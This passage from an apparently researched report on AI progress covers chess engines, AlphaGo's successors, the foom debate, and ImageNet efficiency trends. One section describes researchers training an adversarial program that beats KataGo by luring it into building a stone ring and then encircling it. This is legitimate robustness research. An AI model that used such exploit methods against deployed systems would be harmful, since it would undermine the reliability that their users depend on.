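| 84% | 56 |
| 95% | 17 |

In the first match, AlphaZero's Elo lead was the largest possible given the number of draws. In the second, 84% of the games were draws, which capped the possible lead at 56 points, and AlphaZero led by 52. It won 26 games for each one it lost, which would be a lead of about 565 points in a game without draws.

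A stronger player can turn some draws into wins, so the limit isn't fixed. But most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and if so, a program that makes no serious mistakes can't lose to anyone. *Truth From Zero?* uses this to estimate the rating of a perfect player. It assumes that a slightly randomised version of a top program would score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. Stockfish was then rated 3226 on TCEC's scale. A player who scored 85% to 90% against it would be rated 300 to 380 points higher, at about 3530 to 3610. A reader objected that a perfect player could steer each game into positions where Stockfish was likely to go wrong, and so score much better. Nobody has settled the figure, and other rating lists use different scales.

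Because of the compression, the slowdown at the end of the Swedish list could mean either that programs improved less after 2018 or that they improved as fast as before but drew more of their games. Direct tests between versions of Stockfish support the second explanation.

### A neural network inside Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced its evaluation function and kept the rest of the engine, including its alpha-beta search. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the replacement, an efficiently updatable neural network that shogi programmers had invented. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can reuse most of the previous calculation and still run on ordinary processors. The developers trained the network on millions of positions that a search of moderate depth had already evaluated.

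According to Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the network halved the number of positions that Stockfish could examine per second. It was still much stronger, because it judged each position better. The developers tested it against the old evaluation at two settings:

| Test | Wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, short thinking time | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 93 |
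| Eight threads, twice the time | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89 |

With more computing power, the network's wins per loss rose from 2.8 to 4.8, but its Elo gain fell slightly because draws rose from 45% to 61% of games.

Stockfish 12, the first official version with the network, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to Chess.com's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers had gained about 47 points a year from version 8 to version 11. At that rate, 130 points would have taken nearly three years, but version 12 came out less than eight months after version 11, which put it about two years ahead of the earlier trend. A contributor to *SPCC*, a forum thread about an early test of the network, guessed that Stockfish would have needed about three years to catch up without it.

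This gain barely appears on the Swedish SSDF list, which Stockfish 10 led at the end of 2019 and Stockfish 12 led a year later. The developers' tests and Chess.com's estimate put these versions about 180 points apart, but their ratings on the list differed by just 44. SSDF used slower, tournament-style games against many opponents, which tend to produce smaller differences than quick games between two versions of one program. Depending on the test, the change in evaluation amounted to either two years' progress or an ordinary year's.

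The network's advantage grew after the handover, from about 90 points at first to about 250 by August 2023, when the developers deleted the old evaluation. The later figure comes from Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. The developers had stopped putting much work into the old evaluation, which was near the end of its S-curve, while the network had plenty of room to improve.

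Some of that improvement came from Leela Chess Zero. For Stockfish 14, released in 2021, the developers trained a larger network on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, along with billions from Stockfish itself. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used a Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. This is a form of distillation between rival designs. It has given Stockfish much of what AlphaZero's method can learn, without the need to adopt AlphaZero's search or hardware.

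Recent versions have brought similar gains each time, according to Stockfish's release notes:

| Version | Year | Elo gain over the previous major version | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2022 | 36 | 9 |
| 16 | 2023 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| 17 | 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | 2026 | up to 46 | 4 |
| 19 | 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the programs swapping colours. Testers often choose openings that favour one side, because otherwise nearly every game would be a draw. The Elo gain therefore depends partly on their choice of openings, and the last two columns don't rise and fall together, so the steadiness of the gains may be partly accidental. Progress can also be measured by thinking time, which draws don't compress. According to the notes for version 17, it is at least six times as fast as version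 14 for about the same quality of analysis. The two releases were a little over three years apart, so software alone made the program about 1.75 times as fast each year.

### Why so many replacements left a steady line

Most of the steps were small because Stockfish's developers could detect and keep very small improvements. Version 11 contained hundreds of changes and gained 50 points over version 10, so the average change was worth a fraction of a point. Detecting such gains takes an enormous number of games. Even after 60,000 games, the result of the first NNUE test was uncertain by about two points either way. Volunteers lend their computers to run the games, and the testing system peaked at 25,600 games a minute during the development of version 11.

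The larger replacements had to compete with programs that were already very good. AlphaZero's first few thousand rating points did not advance the frontier, because Stockfish had already reached that level. AlphaZero's method was a real advance, but it reached public programs in stages, through Leela in 2018 and 2019, Stockfish's new evaluation in 2020 and Leela's training data in 2021. Each stage added tens of points, or at most about a hundred. In 2020, Stockfish with its new network and Leela performed about equally in Chess.com's tests, despite their different searches and hardware.

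The steady line in chess also depended on decades of earlier work. In shogi, or Japanese chess, draws are rare and the best programs had only recently beaten human champions. The same AlphaZero algorithm, with almost the same settings, trained on shogi for 12 hours and overtook the champion program, Elmo, in about two. In their 2017 match, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 rating points. Its learning curves in the two games were much alike, but its lead over the best existing program was four times as large in shogi.

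## Go: from AlphaGo to MuZero

Go programs were much weaker than shogi programs when neural networks arrived. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A position typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so searching far ahead is hard. Go also has no simple measure of who is winning, whereas a chess program can judge this fairly well by counting pieces.

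The first Go program dates from 1968. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017. Crossing the human range therefore took at least 30 years, but the last part, from strong amateur to world champion, took only about two.

### One stone a year

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In the Ing challenge, where programs played strong teenagers, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but stayed the same for three years at another time.

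In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no formula for judging positions. The program plays many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, from a position to the end and counts who wins. It then runs more rollouts on the moves that have done best so far. This brought programs to a strong amateur level, although the long-run pace of improvement stayed at about one stone a year, as far as the patchy early records show. Perhaps half of the progress came from faster hardware. Doubling the number of rollouts added roughly 100 Elo points, but the gain shrank as the number grew.

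By 2015 the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS, a popular Go server. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap.

### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win. Each step of the search follows the move with the highest value of

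Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of times it has tried all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and T is 100. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.5 and N = 60 gets 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63, while a neglected move with Q = 0.4, P = 0.1 and N = 1 gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the search looks at the neglected move next. With more visits its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to it only if its results are good.

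DeepMind trained the policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. This took three weeks on 50 graphics chips. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A day of self-play produced a version that won more than 80% of its games against the original. DeepMind used this version to generate training data for the value network, which took another week to train.

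The value network at first memorised its training data, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, its error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, and the two errors became almost equal, at about 0.23.

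The paper gives ratings for AlphaGo with some of its parts removed, all on one machine with eight graphics chips:

| Parts in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts only | 1457 |
| Policy network without search | 1517 |
| Search with both networks, no rollouts | 2177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| All parts | 2890 |

Crazy Stone's rating on the same scale was 1929, so AlphaGo with rollouts alone was weaker than the existing programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 176 graphics chips, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time.

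### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind calls the version that beat him AlphaGo Fan. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compare it with three successors. TPUs are Google's specialised AI chips:

| System | Best-known result | Source of training | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 176 graphics chips | 3144 |
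| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Human games, then stronger self-play | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan, and its value network learned from games played by the full program, including its search. AlphaGo Master introduced a new network design and training method, but its training still started from human games, and it kept some handcrafted inputs and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero dropped all three and began by playing random moves.

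AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs both move probabilities *p* and a predicted result *v*. During self-play, a search of 1,600 steps turns *p* into better probabilities, π, and the game ends with a result *z* of +1 or −1. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target to imitate. The search contributed a lot of strength even at the end. Without it, the final network was rated 3055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan with all its chips.

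A new version of the network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one, a lead of about 35 Elo points, so the run progressed in many small steps.

DeepMind also tested how much the new network design mattered by training four designs on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's convolutional layers with residual blocks, a design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Together, the two changes added about as much as the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master.

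### Three days and forty days

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random moves both times:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches | 700,000 | 3.1 million |

The smaller network passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72. With a lead of less than about 600 rating points, it would have had under a 5% chance of winning all 100 games, so it was probably rated at least 4340. The larger network ended at 5185, probably no more than about 850 points higher. It had played six times as many games, with roughly twice the computation per position, so its training used about twelve times the compute that had taken the smaller network from random play to superhuman strength.

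This fits the usual pattern of falling returns and a larger successor, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the larger network from that of longer training. DeepMind did not publish a forty-day run of the smaller network or a three-day run of the larger one. The smaller network may also not have reached its limit. It gained at least 600 points in the second half of its run, when DeepMind also cut the learning rate tenfold twice. Cutting the learning rate later lifted KataGo off a plateau.

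"Three days" also understates the computation. At around 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, one machine would take about 12 years to play 4.9 million games, and more than 70 years to play the second run's games.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and Atari

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues report that after 34 hours of training in Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

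MuZero followed in 2019. Its predecessors used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero instead uses a network that learns to predict the consequences of a move as a list of numbers, along with the best replies and the likely winner. In Go it slightly surpassed AlphaZero with a smaller network. By then DeepMind was mainly extending the method to more kinds of task.

The new task was a set of 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers had used since DeepMind's DQN program learned to play many of them from the screen image and the score. The usual scale sets random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. DeepMind's published results for five of its systems are as follows:

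| System | Year | Median score over 57 games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 79% |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 223% |
| R2D2 | 2019 | 1,920% |
| MuZero | 2019 | 2,041% |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 1,933% |

The large gain from Rainbow to R2D2 came with nearly 200 times as much playing experience. A version of MuZero limited to the same 200 million screen images as DQN and Rainbow had a median of 731%. At equal experience, the medians for DQN, Rainbow and MuZero were 79%, 223% and 731%, roughly tripling each time.

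Agent57 was the first system to beat the human tester in all 57 games, though its median score makes it look like a step back. MuZero scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of actions before earning any points, and was below the human level in several other games. The median does not reflect such failures. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, observed that Atari programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before moving well past it. That was true of the typical game, but programs took another five years to reach human level in the hardest ones.

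### How many years early?

An amateur rank on KGS corresponds to about 230 Elo points, so the old pace of one stone a year was about 230 points a year. This makes it possible to express AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone in years. DeepMind tested the October 2015 program with different numbers of graphics chips:

| Graphics chips | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
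| 1 | 2181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2738 | 809 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 176 | 3140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |

The program that beat Fan Hui was thus about five years ahead of Crazy Stone, and slightly less ahead of the trend, since Crazy Stone's version was already some months old. AI Impacts lists only jumps of at least ten years, so it would leave this one out. At 230 points a year, Crazy Stone's successors would have reached Fan Hui's rating of 2908 in a little over four years. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo to have broken the trend by a decade because DeepMind said people had expected the victory to be at least a decade away, but that expectation came from expert opinion rather than the trend in ratings.

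Hiroshi Yamashita made a more accurate forecast than the experts. Brundage notes that in 2011 Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed for a few years, so some of AlphaGo's gain was a return to the earlier trend. Other programs were also starting to use neural networks. Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, and a program by one or two researchers at Facebook had improved by two or three dan in a few months.

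Brundage argues that much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware, because on one graphics chip it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. That comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGo, since Crazy Stone did not use graphics chips and could not have benefited from the 176 that AlphaGo used. An algorithm that makes good use of more hardware is itself an advance. Another adjustment is to give Crazy Stone AlphaGo's 1,202 ordinary processors instead of its own 32. At 100 points per doubling, this would add at most about 520 points, leaving AlphaGo three years ahead. Adjusting for hardware therefore reduces the jump from five years to between one and three.

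The later versions are harder to explain this way. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs. AlphaGo Lee's improvement over AlphaGo Fan took five months but would have taken 2.6 years at the old pace, and AlphaGo Master's took ten months instead of 4.9 years. AlphaGo Zero gained 3,256 points over Crazy Stone in about two years, which would have taken 14 years at the old pace. The sequence as a whole was about twelve years ahead of the trend, enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold, though no single version met it.

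The twelve-year figure is uncertain. The conversion of 230 points per rank comes from amateurs, and nobody knows what it means far above the level of the best humans. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo's ratings are unrealistically high when based only on games between its own versions, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. But the ratings of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero still depend on games between programs.

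### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero's success favoured his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very rapid rise in one AI system's abilities. As he recalled, Hanson had expected an AI's overall design to matter less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies, which would stop any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, came from one laboratory and discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it was the strongest version of AlphaGo. Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them in two years. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that he had not predicted how fast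 it would improve.

The record supports him on human knowledge. DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human players, and the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours, even though the self-taught version was worse at predicting professionals' moves. But most of the improvement came before DeepMind discarded human knowledge. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already achieved 77% of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

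His point about a single laboratory holds for a limited time. DeepMind was well ahead in 2016 and 2017, but Facebook had a strong reproduction of its method by mid-2018, and KataGo later matched that reproduction with far less computation. The method was simple, so it was easy to copy once DeepMind had published it.

Hanson replied that the question had always been whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected general AI to need that complexity too, so he learned little from the discovery of another good tool.

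AlphaGo's successors give some evidence against this. The programs became simpler as they became stronger, losing their rollouts, handcrafted inputs and second network, and MuZero used one method for Go, chess, shogi and Atari. Yet DeepMind trained a separate network for every game, and each game had a clear score and could easily be played millions of times, which is true of few jobs. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo thought much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. They combined a simple design with a lot of compute, and in his view beat many programs that were more specialised, without extra training for each task.

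### Christiano's argument from investment

Christiano's explanation, that Go programs were easy to improve because few people had worked on them, fits the years before 2015 well. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the leading programs. Brundage puts DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also suspected that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. The hardware-adjusted figure of one to three years gives this some support.

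He expected Go ratings to look smooth when plotted against research spending. DeepMind's team does not seem to have grown much after AlphaGo Fan, since the first paper has 20 authors and the AlphaGo Zero paper 17, but ratings rose by another 2,041 points. Training compute did grow, probably around a thousandfold. If each tenfold increase added 500 points, as in Jones's experiments with Hex, compute would account for about 1,500 of the 2,041. If each added 220, as Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago, it would account for only 660. DeepMind's comparison of network designs suggests that the new design added about 1,200 points, leaving some 840 for compute and everything else. Spending probably explains a good part of the rise, but a better design also made the compute more productive.

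Christiano's test compares a system with what its developers could have built six months earlier. It gives an awkward result for Go. By the published ratings, AlphaGo Fan would have won about 3% of its games against AlphaGo Lee, which came five months later. But either version would have been far stronger than any commercial program, so a customer who needed a Go program could have managed with the older one.

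It is also unclear how smooth progress was inside DeepMind. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, lists questions whose answers could settle this, such as how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. The ratings for incomplete versions of AlphaGo show that intermediate strengths were possible, but not when DeepMind reached them.

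The argument later moved to Atari games. In November 2021 Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a modified MuZero that reached about the human median after two hours of play in each game. He thought the result, if true, straightforwardly refuted Christiano's view of modern AI. EfficientZero was much better at learning from little experience, but other systems had far surpassed human scores years earlier by playing for longer. Its result therefore counts as a jump if the measure that matters is playing time, but not if it is score.

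### Beating KataGo by playing badly

A program with a very high rating can still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It could play an unlimited number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn which positions KataGo misjudged. Human amateurs could easily beat this program, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

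Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved. The same trick worked against other leading Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without computer help during play.

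No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 97% score puts the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, and KataGo is far above an ordinary amateur, so the adversary should easily beat the amateur, but it loses. Rating each player with a single number means assuming that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. That assumption works well enough when everyone is trying to play good Go, but not when one player has trained only to exploit another.

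More self-play may not remove such weaknesses, because a program that never builds such a ring, or never attacks one, gets little practice at defending it. AlphaGo Zero had shown a milder form of the problem. Human beginners learn ladders, a capturing pattern, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than many harder ideas. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and researchers also tried repeated rounds of training against new adversaries and a different network design. In tests published in 2024, new adversaries still won most of their games against each of these defences.

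## Image recognition: AlexNet and its successors

AlphaGo Zero's residual blocks came from image recognition. Image recognition researchers competed in the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained on the same photographs and were scored on the same hidden test, so the results are a cleaner record of progress than most.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the competition worked. The organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog. The teams then ran their programs on at least 100,000 further photographs without seeing the labels. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and paid online workers had voted on whether each one showed the intended object.

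Each photograph had a single official label, even if it showed several things, so the organisers let a program name five categories and counted a mistake only if none of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs with such a mistake. The stricter top-1 error is the share for which the program's first choice didn't match the label.

| Year | Winner | Developers | Top-5 error |
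|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 16.42% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Clarifai | 11.74% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | 6.66% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Research institute of China's public security ministry | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.25% |

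The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues, the ResNet figure is from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the last two are from slides published by ImageNet.

### What each successor changed

For the winners of 2010 and 2011, researchers wrote formulas that picked out features such as edges and textures, and a fairly simple statistical model then learned which features went with which label. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned the features as well. It was a convolutional network, in which small filters slide across the picture and respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

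Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989, but before 2012 a shortage of labelled photographs and computing power held such networks back. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving neural networks to graphics chips at first made them 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 more than 35 times faster. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two such chips, which would have taken about half a year at a thirty-fifth of the speed.

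The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the best error rate would not have improved that year. Other teams soon copied the approach. In 2013 nearly every entry used convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's score.

The two best entries of 2014, GoogLeNet and VGG, both used many more layers than AlexNet. VGG, from the University of Oxford, stacked up to 19 layers, which required extra computation. GoogLeNet avoided much of that computation by compressing the data before each computationally intensive filter. Suppose a layer has 256 channels and its filters cover 3×3 points. Computing 256 new channels takes 9 × 256 × 256, or about 590,000 multiplications at each point. If a layer of 1×1 filters first reduces the 256 channels to 64, the two steps together take 256 × 64 + 9 × 64 × 256, or about 164,000. VGG's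 error was 7.3%, close to GoogLeNet's, but GoogLeNet was much more efficient. When Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained both designs for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, GoogLeNet reached every level of accuracy with less compute than AlexNet. An 11-layer VGG always needed more compute than AlexNet, though it ended up more accurate.

Adding still more layers then stopped helping. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks did worse even on their own training photographs, so memorisation could not be the reason. This was odd, because a deep network can in principle do anything a shallower one can, by having its extra layers pass their input along unchanged. The training algorithm wasn't finding that solution. ResNet made it easy to find with skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the result:

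output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the block's layers compute from it. If the weights in F are close to zero, the block leaves x almost unchanged, so an extra block does little harm and can gradually learn a useful correction. The winning design had 152 layers and used batch normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each layer within a steady range. According to Hernandez and Brown, that technique alone had cut the compute needed to train an earlier network to a given accuracy by a factor of 14.

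SENet was a smaller change. *Squeeze and Excitation Networks* (2018) places it in a line of work on the components inside image recognition networks. SENet adds units that strengthen or weaken each channel based on the whole image, and developers can insert these units into an existing design for little extra compute.

Before EfficientNet, designers often enlarged a network in only one respect, such as depth, which left it badly proportioned. The Google researchers who published EfficientNet in 2019 used an automatic search to find a good small network, then increased its depth, width and input image resolution together in fixed proportions.

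Vision transformers, which followed in 2020, dropped convolution and instead cut a picture into square patches, which they process much as a language model processes words. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which helps when training images are scarce. A transformer has to learn this from examples, so it does best with far more data than the contest supplied. Andrej Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as LeCun's 1989 network, and it performed so poorly that a researcher who had tested the idea only at that scale would have rejected it.

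### Was AlexNet a jump?

AlexNet cut the error by 9.4 points in a year, after a fall of 2.4 points the year before. At the previous year's rate, that drop would have taken 3.9 years, so it came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures the jump on two other scales. It comes to four years on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error counts equally, and six years on the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of photographs per mistake. All three figures are below the project's ten-year threshold.

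This finding is fragile because the earlier trend is based on only two contests. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same three calculations would give jumps of about 8, 10 and 14 years. The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between those two contests and another 90 before AlexNet's, so the tests differed slightly. A safer conclusion is that AlexNet was several years ahead of a poorly measured trend.

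The later contests provide a better comparison:

| Year | Fall in error, in points | Halvings of the error | Photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 9.4 | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 4.7 | 0.48 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 5.1 | 0.82 | 15 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 0.90 | 28 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 33 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 44 |

AlexNet made by far the largest improvement in percentage points, and progress mostly fades afterwards. Measured in halvings of the error rate, GoogLeNet and ResNet both improved more than AlexNet did. In photographs per mistake, AlexNet gained only about two, while ResNet gained 13. Someone who corrects a program's mistakes by hand would care most about percentage points, since they determine how much work is left. Halvings seem best for judging the pace of research, because progress measured this way doesn't have to slow as the error nears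 zero.

On that scale AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster period than an isolated jump. The error halved 0.71 times a year from 2011 to 2015, and 0.33 times a year after that, although many more people were working on the problem by then. According to Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 123 in 2014 and 172 in 2016. AlexNet probably caused much of that growth by showing that its approach worked.

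Programs also crossed the range of human performance quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* names AlexNet as the first entrant to beat its benchmark for a human beginner. The better of two trained people had a top-5 error of 5.1%, and a Microsoft team reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), months before ResNet. Programs therefore took about three years to cross this range, compared with at least 30 in Go.

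The exact date when machines passed the human score means little. The human figure comes from 1,500 photographs, so chance could have moved it by about a point in either direction. People made most of their errors on fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, and on categories they didn't know were available. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

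### Forty-four times less compute

A falling error rate mixes better methods with greater spending. To separate them, Hernandez and Brown fixed the accuracy and asked how much compute each later design needed to reach it. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of a single AlexNet. (The Toronto team's winning entry did better by averaging several networks.)

| Design | Year | Reduction in compute compared with AlexNet |
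|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 times |

EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half the compute. Over the whole period, the required compute halved about every 16 months. Under Moore's law, with computing per dollar doubling every two years, the same amount of computing would have become 11 times cheaper. The compute needed to match a standard ResNet's accuracy halved about every 17 months, so Hernandez and Brown's choice between the two targets made little difference to the pace.

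None of the contest's winners after 2014 appears in the table. VGG and ResNet advanced the record for accuracy, while MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were designed to use little compute, advanced the record for efficiency. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, compares this pattern to a two-stage cycle in the chip industry, in which developers first use a lot of compute to reach a new ability, and then they or others reduce the compute it requires.

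The figure of 44 omits AlexNet's own contribution, because no earlier design had reached the same accuracy and could serve as a comparison. Hernandez and Brown think such first achievements account for more progress than the efficiency gains that follow, and may themselves involve a hundredfold gain in efficiency or more. This is plausible but hard to check, because testing it would require scaling up the methods of 2011 until they matched AlexNet.

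### Compute, data or better methods?

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to estimate directly how much compute, data and better methods each contributed to progress. They fitted to published results a formula that predicts a model's top-1 accuracy from its compute, its number of training photographs and its year, which stands in for better methods.

Dividing the credit is awkward because the factors interact. Suppose better methods alone would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, more compute alone would raise it to 68%, and both together raise it to 80%. Methods add 10 points if they come first and 12 if they come second, so their average contribution is 11. Compute adds 8 or 10, an average of 9. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over every possible order in this way, a calculation known as the Shapley value, and got these shares:

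| Comparison | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to a 50-layer ResNet | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to the vision transformer ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| 50-layer ResNet to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Better methods accounted for most of the early progress in image recognition, and compute and data became more important later. Nearly all of the benefit from better methods came from using compute more efficiently, and very little came from learning more from each photograph.

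Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate is that better methods halved the required compute every nine months, but the 95% range runs from 4 to 25 months and includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. In the same model, the halving time depends on the target, from 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% to less than one month for 88%, because an old design would need an enormous amount of compute to reach 88%. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few early models to estimate a changing one, so their result can't show whether methods improved faster or slower over time.

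### Old networks with new recipes

"Better methods" include both a network's design and how developers train it, and a new model usually changes both. Retraining an old network can separate their effects. Karpathy took LeCun's 1989 network and added modern techniques one after another, including dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, and a newer rule for adjusting the weights. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the network's error fell by more than half without more data or compute.

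Hernandez and Brown found the same effect by accident. Many of their networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass through the data, immediately after a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the networks often needed two to four times less compute to reach that accuracy, and their final accuracy did not change meaningfully.

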